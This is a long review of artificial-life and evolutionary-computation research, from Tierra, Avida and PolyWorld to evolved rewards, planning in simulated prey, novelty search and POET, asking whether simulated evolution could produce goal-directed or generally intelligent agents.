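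Some hosts of about 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got past it. Other creatures evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran one of these creatures' copying routines, the routine reset the parasite's processor so that it copied that creature from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Creatures of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and later cheats of 27 instructions inserted themselves between these creatures. Parasites also helped maintain variety. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and only eight remained after 30 million steps. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

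These arms races resemble the ones Humphrey's social hypothesis relies on, but they did not lead to ever more capable programs. In Ray's longest runs, which gave no advantage to any size, creatures stayed at around 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. They then shifted to between 400 and 800 instructions within one or two million steps, and none of these communities later settled in a substantially larger range. Two died out after their dominant creatures had grown further. Ray suspected that their genomes had become too long for the mutation rate, which is plausible. With one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, at least 92 per cent of the copies of an 80-instruction creature are perfect, but only about 37 to 67 per cent of the copies of a 1,000-instruction creature are.

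### Creatures with bodies

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims went back to choosing parents by a score, but evolved far more elaborate creatures. They had bodies made of jointed blocks and lived in a simulated physical world. Their genes described the body and a network that received signals from sensors and drove the joints. Each population had about 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to produce the next generation. A hundred generations took around three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

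Selection for swimming speed produced paddlers and long creatures that moved like water snakes, and selection for speed on land produced crawlers, hoppers and inchworms. Sims designed none of these movements. The creatures also exploited any weakness in the scoring. A tall creature could reach a high speed by falling over, so he let each one collapse and settle before measuring its speed. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions outtakes that show other unexpected ways of cheating. It also explains that the creatures came from many independent simulations, each with selection for a different task.

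Their skills were narrow. When Sims moved a water snake onto land, he had to evolve it further before it could crawl. Some of the creatures that followed a light reached it wherever he put it, which makes them seem the most goal-directed. But he could make a follower flee just by reversing the signals from its light sensors. This suggests that the sensors controlled its movement directly, with no expectation of what reaching the light would bring.

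In the same year, Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* described a simulated world with no set task. Budarham's 1998 review quotes Yaeger's list of what a PolyWorld creature can do: move, turn, attack, eat, mate and light up. A creature has to find food or kill for it, and it passes on its genes only if it mates. The genes lay out its neural network, but the network also changes during the creature's life through Hebbian learning, which adjusts the connection between two units according to how active both are. PolyWorld therefore had an inner loop, which Tierra's programs lacked. But Hebbian learning uses no reward, and later experimenters had to let reward signals evolve as well.

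Yaeger's project page, *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*, reports that different runs produced flocking, foraging and the avoidance of attackers. These behaviors are more lifelike than anything in Tierra, but they are what one would expect from simple animals in a world of food and enemies. *Polyworld*, the text of a talk by Yaeger, counts a simulation as successful if the organisms can reproduce and keep up their numbers, which plenty of animals with very limited minds can do.

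### The Avida experiment

The clearest result of this period concerns the steps by which complex features evolve. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a system like Tierra in which programs copy themselves with errors and each new program replaces a neighbour or its parent. Unlike a Tierra program, an Avida program can earn extra processor time by reading 32-bit strings and outputting exactly the right answer for one of nine logic functions.

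The programs' only logical instruction was NAND, which compares two strings and gives 0 wherever both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. They had to build the other functions from it. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), gives 1 wherever the two strings agree. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by a factor that doubled with each additional NAND operation the function needed.

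| Functions | NAND operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program that performed all nine logic functions would get about 33.6 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. It then ran for nearly 16,000 generations, based on how fast the ancestor copied itself. Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward.

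| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

All 50 populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried more programs than the populations rewarded for everything. They averaged 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection could not favour programs that were partway to EQU. The failures do not prove that success was impossible. If each population had had a 6 per cent chance of success, all 50 would still have failed about one time in twenty.

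No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU typically performed seven of the eight simpler functions, but each function was missing from at least one of them. This was true even of XOR, which gives 1 wherever the strings differ and needs only one more NAND operation to become EQU. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, EQU evolved mostly by reusing existing instructions. The first program to perform it needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

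Some of the steps toward EQU reduced fitness. In that population, the last mutation before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had this combination of instructions, but one of their offspring had the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Selection cannot favor a mutation for what it later makes possible, so the programs that carried these mutations were lucky to reproduce in time.

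A reader might object that Lenski's team biased the experiment by rewarding functions that lead towards EQU. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good defence of the theory, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence. The team could reward the steps to EQU because they could list every simple logic function and count the operations each one needs. Nobody has a similar list of steps to general intelligence, so a programmer would have to guess them or build a world in which such steps happen to be advantageous.

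### Measuring whether evolution has stalled

Mutation alone keeps producing new programs, so watching a simulation cannot show whether it is still producing useful ones. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every genotype a counter that goes up by one for each time step it survives, assuming that useful designs last longer. They then track the number of genotypes (diversity), their average counter value, and how often new genotypes last long enough to suggest they are useful.

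Some genotypes survive by chance, so the researchers run a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Births and deaths happen at the same times in the shadow as in the original, but the program picks at random which individuals reproduce and die. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive. This measure gives three classes of evolution: no adaptive activity, activity that continues within limits, and activity that grows without limit.

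Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, a simulation by Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate in a world with a steady supply of resources. With mutation rates near zero or near one, Echo showed no adaptive activity. At intermediate rates, and when the agents interacted often, useful new genotypes kept appearing but diversity stopped growing. They compared these results with two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept rising, except during mass extinctions, over the roughly 540 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. The researchers classified life on Earth as unbounded and suspected that no existing simulation was.

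The contrast is real, but it is partly due to Echo's small size. An Echo world cannot contain more genotypes than agents, and its supply of resources limits the number of agents, so its diversity was bound to level off. The Earth may also have a limit that life has not yet reached. The researchers acknowledge that the fossil record exaggerates the rise in diversity, because recent rocks are easier to study than old ones. None of these measures is about intelligence, so a world that kept producing new kinds of beetle would count as unbounded even if the beetles never became more intelligent.

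PolyWorld allowed a more direct test, because its creatures had brains. In 2006, Yaeger and Olaf Sporns found that the complexity of the creatures' neural activity increased over the generations. Their measure of complexity is high when parts of a network do different things but still influence one another. Selection may not have caused the increase. Creatures that start simple have little room to become simpler, so random change alone will make some more complex and raise the average. Biologists call this a passive trend, and they call a trend caused by selection a driven trend. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) separated the two in PolyWorld and found that, within a single species and way of life, selection always drove the change in complexity, but not always upwards. This fits the biology, where a larger brain is often not worth the energy it uses.

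### Why these worlds produced no more

All these systems produced narrow competence. Tierra's programs became good at copying and at exploiting other programs' copying, and each of Sims's creatures did one thing. A single Avida program could end up performing all nine functions, but its lineage took thousands of generations to find them, and no individual program could have worked out a tenth function. PolyWorld's creatures could learn, but they are only known to have used learning to feed, flock and stay alive.

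Researchers disagreed about what was missing. Ray blamed fixed scores, and Sims's creatures illustrate his point, since selection for swimming speed favors only faster swimmers. But Tierra had no score and also settled into long periods with little change. Barricelli's complaint that his organisms had nothing to play with seems closer to the truth. Programs in Tierra competed only for memory and processor time, which they could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently or using other programs' code. Tierra posed no unfamiliar problems, so the ability to solve them would not have helped a program, and the extra instructions would have taken time to copy.

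Another possibility is that the worlds were too small. Avida's 3,600 places and 16,000 generations give roughly 57 million lives per population, while a single millilitre of bacterial culture can hold a billion cells. Computers have since become much faster, which might solve this problem. But the populations rewarded only for EQU tried almost twice as many programs as those rewarded for all nine functions, and none of them evolved EQU. More attempts help little when the intermediate steps aren't rewarded, which is one reason later researchers tried other remedies, such as rewarding novelty itself.

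## How selection can produce agents with goals

Karl Sims's light-following creatures seem to have had reflexes rather than goals. Reflexes require few resources and work from birth, so selection should keep them unless creatures controlled in some other way leave more offspring.

Chiappe and MacDonald proposed that humans instead inherit values, such as a liking for food and a dislike of thirst, and learn how to satisfy them. An animal that does this may still act from habit unless it also plans. Simulated evolution has produced inherited values, but the evidence that it can produce planning is much weaker.

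### Why a few values can replace many reflexes

Suppose a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It is either hungry or not, and either thirsty or not. A fixed table with a response for every situation needs 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 entries. If the food and water can be in any two of the four corners, there are 12 arrangements and the table needs 1,728 entries. If the best response also depends on which square a predator is on, the table needs 36 times as many.

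| What can vary | Entries in a fixed table | Inherited values |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's position, hunger and thirst | 144 | 4 |
| Also where the food and water are | 1,728 | 4 |
| Also where a predator is | 62,208 | 5 |

The animal could instead inherit four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and a fifth for being close to a predator. The same values work in every arrangement because food relieves hunger wherever it is.

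A long table is hard for evolution to build and keep. Most of its entries cover situations that a given individual never meets, so selection hardly acts on them, while mutation can change any of them. If copying changes one entry in 10,000, about one offspring in 500 will inherit the largest table unchanged, compared with 1,999 in 2,000 for the five values.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because one reflex can cover many situations. An animal that turns towards the smell of food doesn't need a separate entry for each square. But this reflex fails when a wall is in the way or the food is too far away to smell. Learning also involves mistakes, so selection should favour inherited values mainly when the things worth having stay the same for many generations but the ways to get them keep changing.

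### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. The action network determined what the creature did, and the evaluation network rated how good its situation was. Learning changed the action network so that the creature did more of what the evaluation network rated as good. Evolution and learning together did better than either did alone, although one population studied in detail eventually died out.

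The evaluation that guides a creature's learning has to be roughly right, or learning will make the creature worse at surviving. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that evaluation and behaviour must therefore evolve together. For example, a taste for fruit is of little use to an animal that can't climb.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* why the ideal evaluation may not simply measure fitness. They define the best reward as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into. The best reward therefore depends on how the learner learns as well as on what it needs.

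Their first experiment used a grid like the one above, with barriers and with food and water in random corners. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after drinking it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

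| The agent's state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would treat a hungry agent the same whether or not it was thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-only reward gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. This penalty had to be small, because agents that valued water too much spent their time drinking and did not eat often enough.

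The method of learning explains why a dislike of thirst helps. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate of the action it has just taken, using the formula

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation),

where *α* sets how fast it learns. If only food brings a reward, the value of food has to spread back from the food to the water one step at a time, over many trips. With a penalty for thirst, drinking brings an immediate improvement. Given unlimited time, the agent should learn to drink under a fitness-based reward as well, so the main benefit is that it learns sooner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make the same point more generally: a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limitations.

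In the second experiment, an agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for anything else it met (−0.05). Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box led to food. Singh and colleagues compare this practice to play and curiosity in animals.

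They found these rewards by trying every candidate on a list, over 54,000 of them in the box experiment. Their results therefore show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether mutation and selection would find them.

### The evolution of fear

Fear is a good candidate for an inherited value, because an animal that gets eaten cannot learn from the experience. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let fear evolve in a simulation without scoring the animals. The simulation had up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Prey gained energy from food, and predators gained it from eating prey. Moving used energy, and individuals with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to reproduce.

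Each animal inherited four numbers, or weights, which determined its reward at every step:

reward = *w*(eat) × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*(act) × effort + 0.1 × *w*(prey) × closeness of the nearest prey + 0.1 × *w*(predator) × closeness of the nearest predator.

In a prey animal, a negative weight on predators works like fear, and a positive weight on other prey works like a liking for company. The weights started near zero and mutated as they passed from parent to child. Newborns inherited no behaviour; each began with a random neural network and had to use its own rewards to learn how to move.

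Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for about 10 million steps and nearly 500 generations of prey. The prey evolved a liking for food in every run. Fear of predators came to dominate in three runs, but in the other two most prey evolved an attraction to predators and a strong attraction to one another. One run contained both strategies. After about 5 million steps, its prey split into two lineages, one that lived in larger groups and one that was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. By 9 million steps, the more fearful lineage was larger.

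When the researchers gave the predators wider mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved more fear and more attraction to one another. When food was scarce, more of the prey avoided one another. When food was plentiful, most prey were attracted to predators, but this result is less reliable because extinctions were common in that setting. It rests on only 5 of 13 runs, and the surviving populations may not have been typical.

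Predators with wide mouths often evolved a *negative* reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept the predators from wiping out their prey. That would help the population, but a predator that ate more than the others would usually leave more offspring. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, because there were only about 22 of these predators at a time, and they may have caught enough prey by accident for the reward to make little difference.

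In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the predators with pits that cost an animal 10 units of energy, when prey normally needed 10 to 20 to survive. In all five runs they analysed, the animals evolved an attraction to the pits, although the researchers had expected fear. Food had built up around the pits because it was dangerous to collect there, so going near them was worth the risk. The evolved value evidently depended on everything that usually came with a pit, not just the harm. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. But the pits were also less deadly than predators, fixed in number and surrounded by food, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

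### Rewards written as programs

Kanagawa and Doya's animals could evolve likes and dislikes only for the four things on the researchers' list. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) of Google DeepMind removed most of this restriction by making each reward a short computer program. They used a simulated card table and three simulated bodies that balance, hop or run.

Their system trains a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, on each reward. It then scores every policy on every reward. A reward and its policy survive only if that policy beats all the others on its own reward and beats random behaviour. Suppose there are three rewards, with these invented scores.

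| | Score for running forward | Score for running backward | Score for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run forward | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Policy trained to run backward | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy trained to jump | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The jumper moves forward faster than the policy trained to run forward, so the forward-running reward dies out and the other two survive. The rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time available and rewards that another policy satisfies better.

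A language model proposes the new rewards in two stages. As Planner, it looks at the scores, picks up to three surviving rewards as parents and describes a change. As Mutator, it turns that description into a program. Bolouri and colleagues compared this method with direct mutation, which has no Planner, and independent generation, in which the model writes each reward without seeing any parents.

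| Method | Skill on own reward | Diversity of behaviour | Win rate on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Direct mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Independent generation | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The first two columns are averages for the final populations in all four environments. Diversity is zero if all policies have the same pattern of scores. Diversity is a weak basis for comparing the methods, because each method's diversity was measured with its own rewards.

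The win rate is a fairer comparison. The researchers took 15 card-playing policies from each method and trained a controller to choose among them on ten tasks fixed in advance. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller with the Habitats policies won 62 per cent of the time against policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The old policies were therefore useful for new goals. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve them, and the lead over direct mutation is modest for an experiment with three runs.

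Much of the variety came from the language model. One policy learned to run backward after the Planner had specified a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", although Bolouri and colleagues present this as a behaviour that evolved without a target. Card rewards based on prime numbers also drew on human knowledge. Diversity in the card world was 62 per cent higher with Gemini 4 Argon as the language model than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it was lower with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash than with 3.5 Flash.

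Selection in Habitats also differs from selection in nature. A reward only has to be learnable and to produce a policy that no other policy can beat on that reward. It does not have to help anything survive. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* displaced the specialists on several other rewards. This is a small example of selection favouring a more general skill, but the Planner then filled the population with new specialities.

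### When planning beats habit

None of these agents has to predict the results of its actions, and prediction takes time and energy. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) looked for conditions in which prediction would be worth that time and energy.

The simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator chased it, moving on average one and a half times as fast. Prey that planned simulated their own moves and the predator's likely replies, examining up to 5,000 possible future situations before each step. Prey that relied on habit chose a complete path from those that had worked before and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went.

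The two did about equally well in open landscapes, because keeping to the edge was usually best, and in dense clutter, where obstacles left few routes. Planning was clearly better only with an intermediate amount of clutter, where patches of cover alternated with open ground, as in a savanna. These landscapes offered several ways to escape, and the best one depended on what the predator did. Planners hid behind obstacles and used them to lead the predator astray. They lost this advantage when they could see no more than five squares ahead, because they could no longer keep track of the predator.

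These results suggest why planning might have become more useful when vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Animals can see roughly 100 times as far in air as in water, so they have more time to choose what to do. Mugan and MacIver also compared the gaps between obstacles in their grids with those in real habitats. Open water resembles the grids that are too simple for planning to help, coral reefs resemble those that are too cluttered, and many land habitats are in between.

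Some of the anatomy fits this account. Fish have a nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, that triggers a very fast escape, and vertebrates that evolved after amphibians lack this circuit. Reptiles are harder to explain, because many live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may take more computation than reptiles can manage. With four possible moves at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering 4,096 sequences, and looking 14 steps ahead, the shortest distance to safety in the simulation, means considering about 268 million. By contrast, following a habit takes no more computation for a distant goal than for a near one.

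An animal can save much of this effort by planning only when it matters. In another test, a prey that followed habits in enclosed areas and planned when it moved into open ones survived about as often as one that planned all the time.

The main weakness of the comparison is how rigid the habits were. Singh's learners also lacked foresight, but they could respond differently in each situation, whereas Mugan and MacIver's habit-driven prey could not change course even if the predator appeared in front of it. They chose this design so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge, since the habits came from the planner's successful escapes. A more flexible habit might have closed part of the gap. Mugan and MacIver also wrote both programs themselves, so their results show where selection would favour planning, but not that selection would produce planning.

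### Returning to remembered places

An agent can develop something like planning without being programmed to plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. Each agent could see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and its reward depended on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The researchers gave it no map or separate model of the world, but its neural network could carry information from one step to the next.

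In landscapes it had never seen, a trained agent first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. It preferred patches where it had seen more food and met fewer predators. The researchers had frozen the network's weights, so this learning took place in the agent's inner loop. From the network's internal activity, they could estimate the agent's past and future positions up to 50 to 100 steps away.

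The claim that this happened without a world model needs qualifying, because the researchers also rewarded accurate predictions of the agent's own position during training. When they removed this extra task, they could no longer read positions from the network, and the agent did worse in large landscapes. Part of the map therefore came from the extra task. Reading a future position from the network also does not prove that the agent plans, since an agent on a familiar kind of route may be predictable without simulating where the route leads.

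### Which agents would pass the devaluation test

Most of these agents would probably fail a strict devaluation test, which requires an agent to change its behavior from the first choice it makes after an outcome loses its value.

Singh's agents look goal-directed because they learned a separate response for each state, going to the water when thirsty and to the food when not. They store only a number for each action, with no record of what it leads to. If the water became poisonous while an agent was elsewhere, the agent would still walk to it and drink. Kanagawa and Doya's prey also have no model of what their actions lead to. In Habitats, a policy behaves the same way whichever reward is used to score it, so changing the value of an outcome has no effect on behavior until someone retrains the policy.

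The ForageWorld agents are more promising, since they use what they have learned about a new place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not report a devaluation test. Making an agent less hungry would not be a strict enough test, because the agent has experienced every level of hunger during training and could have learned a response to each. A better test would let the agent find patches of two kinds of food, make one kind harmful when the agent eats it somewhere else, and see which remembered patch it visits next.

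Only Mugan and MacIver's planner clearly meets the standard. It compares imagined outcomes before every move, so if its programmers changed the value of an outcome, its next choice could change at once. But its programmers designed it to plan this way. To test whether evolution would produce such an agent, researchers could let the number of imagined steps mutate, make each one use energy, and run populations in open, patchy and densely cluttered landscapes. If Mugan and MacIver are right, planning should spread mainly in the patchy landscapes.

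## The search for evolution that does not stall, 2008 to 2026

Even if a simulation evolved creatures that plan, they would have to evolve further to reach general intelligence, and most simulations stop producing anything interesting long before that. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) explain in *Open-endedness* that a typical evolutionary program runs for perhaps a couple of days before it settles on a solution or gets stuck. Evolution on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call this capacity open-endedness, and since 2008 they have tried several ways to build it into their programs.

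### What counts as open-ended

Researchers do not agree on how to define evolution that does not stall. Carlo Maley emphasised increasing complexity in 1999, Russell Standish emphasised the production of novelty in 2003, and Mark Bedau's statistics measure how many new designs last longer than chance would allow. A fairly dull system can do well on such measures. Geb, a simulated world built by Alastair Channon, passed the hardest version of Bedau's test, but Stanley and colleagues remark that anyone watching these worlds could see creatures learning to chase one another or grow faster, and not much else. They suspect that what counts as an innovation depends partly on point of view, since gears on a bicycle are an improvement only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

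*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes an observer in its definition of open-endedness. A system produces a series of results, such as aircraft designs, and the observer tries to predict later results from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its results are both novel and learnable.

Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting result number *T* after seeing the first *t* results. The results are novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later result with a larger error. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier results always reduces the error in predicting a given later one. These invented figures meet both requirements:

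| Designs seen so far | Error on design 10 | Error on design 20 | Error on design 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The designs are novel because the errors rise along each row, and learnable because the errors fall down each column. A television showing random noise would not stay novel for long, because an observer who has learned the noise's distribution has nothing more to discover. If the television kept switching to unrelated kinds of noise, it would continue to surprise the observer, but the earlier channels would not help predict the next one. The result also depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn anything from aircraft designs, an engineering student could, and an alien who already knew far more about flight would find nothing new in them.

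The definition is precise, but nobody can confirm that a system is novel in this sense by watching it for a limited time, because the definition also covers future results. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time limit. A larger problem for anyone interested in general intelligence is that an open-ended system can be narrow. Their first example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from, but it could only play Go.

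Another approach is to identify what open-ended evolution requires. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial. The first individual has to meet it too.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
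4. Their bodies and behaviour must be able, in principle, to become larger and more complex without limit.

Trees and giraffes illustrate the second condition. Trees evolved as one way to survive and reproduce, and they made it possible for giraffes to live by eating high leaves. Stanley has since relaxed the third condition, because a program on a fast enough computer could let every individual interact with every other.

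Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, arguably met all four of Soros and Stanley's conditions. Its programs had to copy themselves, new hosts gave parasites something to exploit, each program searched for the code it used, and only memory size limited a program's length. Yet evolution in Tierra settled into long periods with little change. Soros and Stanley claimed only that the conditions are necessary, so this result does not refute their claim, but a programmer who meets the conditions still cannot count on open-ended evolution.

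### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

It is hard to evolve general intelligence by measuring it and letting the most intelligent creatures reproduce. Hahm points out in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* that there is no agreed measure of intelligence that works across species, and that creatures often find ways to raise a single score without becoming more capable. Even an accurate measure of progress can fail if the problem is *deceptive*, meaning that the changes that raise the score lead away from the solution. For example, pulling your fingers apart tightens a woven finger trap, so you have to push them together first to escape.

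Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used a simple maze to study deception, in which the score steers evolution away from the solution. An evolved neural network controlled a simulated robot that sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. But the maze had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. A robot that got only partway along the correct route would score worse than one stuck in a dead end, so selection would remove it.

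Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that other robots have not. The program compares each robot's final position with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. A robot's novelty is

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ),

where *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* most similar earlier results. In the maze, the distance is the square of how far apart two robots finished.

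Suppose the goal is at (0, 10) and three robots have already finished in a dead end at (0, 7), (1, 7) and (0, 6). One new robot finishes slightly further into the dead end, at (0, 8), and another follows a different corridor to (9, 2). The first is 2 units from the goal and the second is about 12, so the first scores better on progress. With *k* set to three, their novelty scores are about 2.3 and 97.3, so novelty search strongly favours the second, which may have found the way around.

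Lehman and Stanley tested two mazes, with 40 runs of each method and up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding novelty | Runs solved by rewarding closeness to the goal | Runs solved by selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 39 | 3 | 4 |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to solve the medium maze, while rewarding progress needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing parents at random. The paper reports three successes for rewarding progress in the hard maze in one passage and four in another, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Every case used the same neuroevolution program, so the failures came from what it rewarded.

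Novelty search also did better than selection for distance at evolving a two-legged walker. Its walkers travelled 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 metres. Selection for distance can get stuck on walkers that fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once those run out, a walker has to stay upright to do something new.

Novelty search works only when there are not too many useless ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could count as novel by wandering to new places outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100, and selecting by the progress score solved it in 2. A world rich enough to produce general intelligence would presumably offer far more ways to be different than the opened maze, most of them useless.

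The winning robots were not general either. Each had to get from one fixed start to one fixed goal, so a network could succeed by learning a single route. The search also runs out of interesting things to find once robots have reached every part of a maze.

*How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* comes closer to general intelligence because it concerns the evolution of learning within a lifetime. Suppose a creature repeatedly chooses between the two arms of a T-shaped maze, where the food is usually on the left but sometimes moves to the right for a while. A creature that always turns left does fairly well immediately. One with a partly evolved ability to learn may do worse, because it makes mistakes and cannot yet reliably correct them. Selection for food therefore favours the fixed response first, and the population may never get past it. Novelty search can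 reward creatures that respond when the food moves, because they behave differently from those that do not. In the T-maze experiments, it did significantly better than selection by score.

If this trap is common, it could help explain why simulated creatures so often remain narrow. It is less clear how nature avoids it. Lehman and Stanley say there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty, but some natural processes have a similar effect. An animal with a new way of life escapes its competitors, and in some species rare types attract mates more easily.

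Later programs combined novelty with quality by keeping many different solutions and trying to improve each kind separately. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of ways for a robot to walk, and when the robot was damaged, it could quickly find one that still worked. A varied collection can therefore help with a problem that the designers did not train for, although the task in this experiment was always walking.

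### Evolving the problems too

Novelty search finds new solutions to a problem a programmer has set. Stanley and colleagues argue that the most powerful open-ended system would also have to produce new problems, as trees did for giraffes. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved a population of mazes together with a population of robots. A robot could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could reproduce if a robot solved it. The mazes became more complex, and the robots evolved to solve them.

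Stanley and colleagues imagine running this program for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system, along with robots that can solve them. They are not sure this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense. The robots might be extraordinarily good at mazes and unable to do anything else, so producing harder problems of a single kind is not enough to produce general intelligence.

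Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied the idea to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course had its own walker. The program repeatedly did three things:

1. It made new courses by slightly changing existing ones, and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. It trained each walker on its own course.
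3. It tried walkers on other courses, and moved a copy to another course if it did better there than the walker already paired with it.

The third step allows progress on one course to help on another. In one case, a walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. Small changes to this gait made it slower, so it took a harder course to get it to stand. The program moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up to get over them. When the program moved this upright walker back to the flat course, it did better than the original.

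The researchers also trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses POET had produced, but this failed. Walkers often learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. Another training method or a different score might succeed, so Hughes and colleagues go too far when they describe such courses as impossible to solve by direct optimization. But the comparison is good evidence that a useful sequence of problems can achieve what extra practice on the final problem cannot. Avida populations rewarded only for their hardest logic function failed in a similar way, although people had chosen the intermediate steps in Avida, while POET found its own.

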